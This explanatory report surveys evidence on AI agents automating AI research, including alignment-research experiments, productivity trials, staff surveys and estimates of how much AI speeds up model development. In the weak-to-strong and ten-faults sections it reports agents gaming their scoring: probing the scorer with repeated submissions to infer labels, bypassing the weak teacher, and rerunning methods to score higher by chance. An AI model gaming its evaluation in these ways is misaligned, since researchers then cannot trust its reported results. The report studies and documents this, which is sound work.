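The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This makes the model look better when the researcher's step failed and worse when it succeeded. Claude may also favour suggestions from other Claude models. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

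These results concern one part of research taste, which is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Choosing a good next step requires some of this judgement, especially recognising a dead end. But a researcher had already chosen the question in every session, so the test cannot show whether Claude would have chosen one worth asking. *IdeaTaste* suggests that models are weak at turning a promising question into an approach that works.

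The results support researchers asking a model for a second opinion more than letting it decide. In the example above, a researcher who always followed the model's advice would do worse at most decisions, while one who could tell good advice from bad would do better at 29% of them.

### Are ideas scarce?

Ideas now seem to be plentiful in at least one company. Anthropic reports that working with highly capable models has led its employees to an explosion of ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations, "far more than we have the capacity to pursue". This is the company's own account, and it doesn't count the ideas or estimate how many are good. But it is consistent with the argument that AI research is limited more by the engineering time and compute needed to test ideas than by a shortage of ideas.

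Anthropic also argues that AI research depends less on brilliant ideas than people think. Advances such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at much of this work.

The counterargument is that a long list of ideas can still contain few good ones. Suppose a team has 200 ideas, of which 10 would work, and can test 20. If it chooses at random, it will find one success on average. Adding another 200 ideas of the same quality would not change that. The team would find two on average if twice as many of its 200 ideas were good, or if it ranked them well enough to make each good idea twice as likely to be tested. Either improvement would help as much as doubling the number of experiments.

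The evidence on agents gives this side some support. Agents' ideas repeat each other, look better before testing than after, and have produced a training program more than nine times slower than the best human one. The models tested range from two years old to fairly recent, so some of these weaknesses may already have shrunk. It also matters how much of AI's progress comes from rare advances, because a company could have a hundred untested ways to shorten the attention window and still lack a good replacement for attention.

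## What happens when an agent is given a whole research project?

Agents can now take a research project from the first hypothesis to the final result if someone has decided in advance how to score it. Without a scoring method, they can still do the engineering, but they have not yet produced good answers. The main evidence comes from three studies published between April and August 2026. Two are from Anthropic and its fellowship programme for outside researchers, and the third is from a team led from Princeton University.

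### Can a weak model teach a stronger one?

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave nine agents an open problem in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. Researchers can study this problem today by using a weak model in place of the person. The weak model labels examples, some incorrectly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the strong model much better than the weak one.

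Here the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The weak model's own accuracy is the floor, and the ceiling is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, so it scores 23%. A method that reaches 79.4% scores 97%. The score is a share of the gap, so if the ceiling were only 62%, a score of 97% would mean a gain of less than two points.

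Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97% within five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including compute for their experiments.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each one a vague direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, and left the rest to the agents. One agent-developed method scored 75% by training the strong model on only half of the examples. It kept the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar texts, since a label that differs from those of similar texts is more likely to be wrong.

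The agents did much worse without the vague directions, soon settling on similar ideas and reaching less than three times the researchers' score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed sequence of steps also hurt their progress, because it stopped them from running a small test of an idea before committing to it.

The comparison with the two researchers is less one-sided than it looks from the scores. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the time the agents spent. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human participants in its later study, their time would have cost $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost. The researchers also tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

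Some agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit unlimited attempts, so they could change the answer to one test example, see whether the score rose, and work out the correct label. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

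Because even honest agents could check their test scores so often, results on new data are a better measure of what they found. Their best method scored 94% on maths and 47% on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 75% on maths but worsened the coding results. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and saw a gain of half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was one that had scored 78%. The 97% method may therefore never have been tried at that scale.

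Anthropic later wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role in the experiment. This included choosing a problem that Anthropic calls unusually well suited to automation, building the score, and removing patterns in the data that would have let agents guess the labels.

### Ten faults in model behaviour

A second study tried the approach on a wider range of problems. It first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure.

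The ten faults included deception, making claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's false belief. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small, publicly available model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a separate model checked that the code matched the description. The agent could not change the paper afterwards to suit the result.

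The score again measured how much of a gap each method closed, this time the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, whose results were combined using a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not score well by fixing the fault in one kind of test and ignoring another. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

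The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

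Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents revised theirs after every result. A researcher whose method made the model worse at maths might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods all scored 20% on average, and chance typically moved each measurement by 3 points, the highest would be about 28% by chance alone.

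They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so people can afford to let many of its attempts fail. The gap might well be smaller in a fairer contest that gave the researchers their scores after each attempt and a week to improve.

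The team also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. Thirty runs that started from one performed about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which vague directions from people helped a lot. Those directions kept the agents from all trying the same thing, whereas here each run started from one specific idea, and all runs shared a survey of earlier research. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The newer model or the shared survey could explain the difference from April.

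The agents' methods were mostly conventional. In 98% of the attempts on sycophancy, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of these attempts became a reported result.

Anthropic also had more success with a large model this time. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In April the agents' method had to carry over from small models to a large one, but here the agent could test every attempt on the large model. However, the agent guided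 its work with the same audit that was used to measure its success, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Anthropic says nobody tested whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks.

### Two questions without a score

Earlier attempts to judge whole projects without a score often relied on peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system passed the acceptance threshold at a workshop. That year, the company Intology also reported that a major conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, which had human help preparing the manuscript.

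However, acceptance is weak evidence of good research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access.

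One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data makes TabPFN less accurate, and explain why the method suits this kind of model.

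The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software around the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft. Most of the team's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. For the personality paper, the agent had picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful", without a good reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. The count could therefore rise because the model had picked up some vocabulary, even if its personality had hardly changed.

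The other agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", since a few failures don't rule out every alternative. The agent then recommended a simpler alarm based on TabPFN's confidence in its predictions, but this alarm closely resembled published methods. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

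The literature searches impressed the reviewers, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak experiments. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the remaining days. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

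The agents had other AI models review their drafts, and these models raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It is unclear how well the AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

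Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They were co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and they published the reviews so that others can check the judgements. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report failure, and they had far less time than the original authors.

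The team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a better dataset, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also used up its budget in just over two days. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and those results will matter more than these two rejections.

### What a score changes

| | Weak model teaching a strong one | Ten faults in model behaviour | Two unpublished questions |
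|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | The researchers | The researchers | The authors of the unpublished papers |
| What did the agents choose? | Methods and experiments, from vague starting directions | Methods and training data | Hypotheses, data, experiments and what counted as evidence |
| Was there a score? | Yes, the share of the gap recovered | Yes, across three to five benchmarks per fault | No |
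| Who judged the outcome? | A program, followed by tests on new data | Automated tests, some using AI judges | The original authors |
| Result | 97%, against 23% for two researchers | Better than the best human idea on all seven faults compared | Two rejections |

Claude Opus 4.8 did well on the ten faults and badly on the two unpublished questions, so the model's capability alone cannot explain the difference. An agent can use a score to see when an approach is failing and when a small change has helped. Without a score, the agent has to decide which data would make a fair test, how many failures justify giving up, and whether the result is good enough. The agents in the shadow evaluation made these decisions poorly.

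But the projects also differed in other ways. The agents in the ten-faults study worked in teams, shared their findings, and only had to beat ideas that people had developed in a day, while the agents in the shadow evaluation had to match months of work by specialists. An expert reviewer might also have rejected a paper about the winning methods from the ten-faults study, since most of them built on familiar techniques.

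The TabPFN question could almost have been a scored project. The agent's alarm can be rated by how often it ranks a harmful change in the data above a harmless one; guessing would score 50%. The alarm scored 76% on artificial changes but only 60% on real ones. The original researchers could have picked a varied set of real data and told the agent to raise the alarm's score on it. Running the project with and without that target would show how much of the failure came from not having one.

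Researchers who build a score therefore do some of their thinking in advance. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in the evaluations. This seems right for problems with good measures, but someone still has to decide whether a better score would answer the original question.

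Other recent work shows a similar pattern. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents trained a raw language model until it matched or beat its developer's finished version on average. The agents used a fixed set of evaluations to guide their work, and succeeded by combining known methods and merging each other's models. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on 56 projects that physicists had based on their own research, and required the results to be correct and publishable. No combination of model and software succeeded in more than 46 of 168 attempts. The agents' main weaknesses were a lack of rigour and expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or errors in execution.

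On Epoch AI's scale, the two scored alignment projects come close to level 4, because people supplied the goal and the measure and the agents did most of the remaining work. The shadow evaluation gave agents similar freedom, but the agents could not yet use it well.

Bad research is also harder to catch when there is no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation found the errors, but they already knew the subject better than almost anyone. A company that gives agents a question nobody has studied will have no such reviewers, and may need to do much of the research itself to check the answer.

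## How much faster does research get?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming and research range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Better models explain part of this spread, since the lowest figure dates from early 2025 and the highest from October 2026. The estimates also measure different things. An agent may cut a task from a day to an hour, yet the researcher may finish only slightly more work in a month, and the company's next model may be hardly better than it would have been without the agent.

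Four quantities are easy to confuse. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Quantity | What it compares | In the attention project |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | Time for the same task with and without AI | The plotting script takes 10 minutes instead of an hour: 6 times faster |
| A person's output (uplift) | Work produced in the same working time | The researcher completes three such projects in the time that two used to take: 1.5 times as much |
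| Speed of a project | Time from the first idea to the finished result | The project takes 10 weeks instead of 12: 1.2 times faster |
| Rate at which AI improves | Progress of the company's models per year | The models gain in 12 months what used to take 13: about 1.1 times faster |

Gains tend to shrink from one row to the next because each row includes more work that agents do not speed up (Amdahl's law). A researcher's total output can still grow more than the speed of any one project, because the researcher can work on a second project while the first waits for chips.

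### Speed on one task

The best-known experiment on this question is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists for open-source projects. They split large jobs into pieces of an hour or two and estimated how long each piece would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI for.

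METR (2026) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. At these averages, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken about 50.

This result is now out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. The developers used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on code they already knew very well. But the gap between what they believed and what METR measured still matters, because many newer estimates are self-reported.

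METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

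For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five, or 45% overall. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Other problems made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

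METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimate is likely too low. It calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit. METR has also considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with or entirely without AI, but this could deter even more of the developers who rely on AI.

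Neither trial studied AI researchers. The closest thing to a measurement inside an AI company is a hand-picked case involving crashing training jobs at Anthropic, in which the agent was 8 to 12 times faster than the company estimated a person would be.

### What people say about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excluded extra charts and tools that nobody would have made by hand.

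Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate their gains. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the real gain would be about 2.8 times. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, since Anthropic's staff had much more practice with AI. The company still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

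Such estimates have risen quickly. A LessWrong discussion started by Wunan cites an earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times. One commenter rejects the figure as inflated, citing METR's first trial. By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier.

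METR collected the October answers through interviews and informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain differs from the whole company's. It is also hard for people to imagine what they would have produced without a tool they use all day.

People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. In METR's survey of AI use, published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the results of the first trial in mind.

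### Why METR distrusted a staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used its employees' opinions as evidence about safety. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The answers have some of the same weaknesses as people's estimates of how much more they produce.

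METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. Five respondents first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR warns that such conversations can push people towards reassuring answers, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

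One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. In its original review (2026), METR listed this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also objected that showing a model cannot replace a researcher does not rule out a large acceleration, which could still happen if agents did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

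### What eight times as much code is worth

Company records count things that only partly reflect useful work. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in its engineers' merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. GitHub's figures call for the same caution. The website, which stores much of the world's software, recorded about one billion saved changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about a 14-fold rise in the yearly rate, but few people would claim that software was improving 14 times as fast.

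Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about researchers' output. He assumes that before they had agents, researchers spent half of their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading and thinking. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = √(code × other work)

If code grows 8 times and the other work stays the same, output grows by √8, or about 2.8 times.

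This version assumes that researchers still spend half of their time on code. In practice, they would probably move some of that time to other work. How much they would move depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. The next table uses Kwa's equations to show what would have to be true for code to have grown eightfold.

| Elasticity | Speed of coding, per hour spent on it | Share of time now spent on code | A researcher's total output |
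|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times faster | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times faster | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times faster | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes. In the first row, extra code is of little use without more thinking, so researchers spend less time coding and produce 8 times as much code only because coding has become enormously faster. In the last row, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding and a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce 8 times as much.

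The result depends much more on whether a new line is worth as much as an old one. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, for which the simple model gives a gain of 2.1 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a gain of 1.6 times.

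Researchers may also code more than is good for their research because coding with agents is fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, which he presents as his personal view, and others at METR disagree with it. But the model leaves out any benefit from AI in the other half of the job, so help with reading or analysis would raise the estimate. Anthropic could settle part of the argument by sampling old and new code and measuring how much of each it could delete without losing function.

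### From more output to finished work

OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher also measures output, but the company's compute was growing at the same time. Agents could have raised the number by leaving fewer chips idle or by making small experiments easier to set up, but OpenAI has not separated their effect from that of the extra compute. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

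Studies of ordinary software work show a similar difference between activity and finished products. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues reports 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Releases are versions that users can install, so they are a better measure of how fast projects move than the number of changes.

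The two figures from Demirer and colleagues are consistent if coding is only part of the work. Suppose the largest increase in activity meant that coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed. If coding had made up about 36% of the work, projects would then finish 1.3 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because more activity does not necessarily mean faster coding, and developers may have put some of the extra activity into making each release bigger.

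There is very little evidence about the speed of whole AI research projects. The companies publish counts of code, tokens and experiments, but apparently not how long their projects take from idea to result. Even with that data, a comparison over time would be difficult because teams with agents may choose more ambitious projects.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

More code does not lead to a proportional increase in finished projects, partly because people have to check it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its agents produce more code.

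Suppose a team of ten people merges 50 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review. Review then takes 25 hours a week, or about 6% of the team's 400 working hours. With 8 times as many changes of the same length, it takes 200 hours, which is half of the team's time. If the team can spare only 100 hours, the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 200 a week. The team then has to write less code, review it less carefully or have agents review some of it.

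Anthropic's automated reviewer could not by itself make up for eight times as much code. In the company's test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. At that rate, eight times as much code with as many bugs per line as before would still cause about 5.3 times as many incidents. Keeping the number of incidents constant would require catching seven out of eight such bugs, or a smaller share if the new code had fewer bugs per line.

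Anthropic has not said how often the reviewer flags code that is fine. Engineers have to spend time on each false alarm, so many of them could make the bottleneck worse. The test also covered only bugs that had caused trouble on a public service. The only visible effect of a mistake in an experiment may be a 0.02 shift in the loss, which would never appear on a list of incidents. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the reviewer catches a third of the errors that matter to them.

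Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss mistakes made by AI. They recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would show how many of the hours saved on writing code go into reading it.

### How fast the models improve

Analysts have to compare a company's recent rate of progress with an earlier one and judge how much of the difference AI caused, because nobody can run a randomised trial on the progress of a whole company. Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

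Faster AI progress does not prove that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new research idea can therefore greatly speed up progress, whether or not agents helped develop it.

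*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the large jump that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". A single model can also raise the average rate of progress for a whole year. If eight months of progress arrive in two and the other ten months go at the old pace, the year contains 18 months of progress, which is 1.5 times the usual rate.

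Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described progress as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. The company also judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

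That statement leaves room for a large effect. A gain of 1.7 times would be less than a doubling, and a doubling that lasted for only one model or came from a human idea would not count either. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the same card put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and that the card for the later Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that follows AI closely, is very worried about the speed of progress.

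In November 2026, METR published the results of its 11 weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's index alone, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

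This estimate and the Opus 5.5 card can both be right. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. At the top of METR's range, AI alone would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. METR also had newer evidence. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

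*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change. The case for a lasting change therefore depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that benchmarks with clear answers may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

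The estimate of 80% is weaker still, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without AI. METR also interviewed only about 15 employees, and readers can't check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

A formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa uses, gives a rough check on whether the estimates of people's output fit the estimates of progress. In it, the gain in AI research speed equals the gain in labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the gain in compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, a company needs a labour gain of about 3.5 times to double its speed. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would have made progress 2.1 times as fast, yet in April the company said that it was well short of a doubling. The twelvefold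 gain reported in October would make progress 3.9 times as fast, far above METR's estimate.

Running the formula backwards turns AI's factor of 1.7 into a labour gain of about 2.7 times. That is close to Kwa's estimate from merged code, but the exponents are guesses and the agreement may be a coincidence. The result suggests that the staff polls overstate the gain, or that the people who answered them gain more than the average employee.

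Mowshowitz points out that the finding surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

In its more recent system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still does not treat its threshold for AI research as crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly disputes this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up its research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. In his statement in ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

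## How may the division of labour change?

As agents write more of the code, the researchers who direct them spend more time writing requests and judging results. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level tasks.

How many agents one person can direct depends on how long each can work before it needs attention. If an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a researcher's time, the researcher can keep four agents busy. If the agents could work for two hours between interruptions, the same researcher could in theory keep 25 busy, but few people could switch between 25 tasks all day without losing track of some.

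### How long can an agent work without help?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in programming, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may need much less time.

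According to figures that Anthropic cites, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, the figure was about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a year after that it was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This task length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. If the trend holds, models could do tasks that take a person days by some point in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

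METR is running out of tasks long enough to test this. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few of the longest, and one lucky result can move it by hours. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the range extended beyond 20 hours, which METR blamed on limited data.

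A success rate of 50% is also too low for many purposes. At 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 drops to 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. If its chance of success changes with task length in the same way for shorter tasks, a rate of 90% would require tasks of only about 7 minutes. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is about three hours, according to Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

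Reliability matters more in a long project because one failed step can spoil the rest. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It would finish all ten without a mistake in about 11% of projects. But a researcher who checked every step would have to repair two on average. An agent can therefore do most of the steps in a project long before it can complete the project alone.

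Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues that agents are far less independent in real research than on METR's tasks. He relies on an OpenAI chart of the work its researchers delegate. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks with an 80% success rate were roughly 15 minutes, a twelfth of the horizon METR measured for Mythos Preview. July was no better than the seven-month average.

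Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a way to score the result. A researcher at OpenAI may send a one-line request and add a detail after seeing the first attempt, which could count as an intervention even if the agent did nothing wrong. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI says success rates generally rose over the same months. This is compatible with Naam's reading if agents succeeded more often but still needed help.

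By contrast, Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most complex tasks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released the underlying sessions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from the agents, the tasks or the classifiers. Naam's figure is better evidence of how much attention agents needed at OpenAI than of what they could do with clearer instructions.

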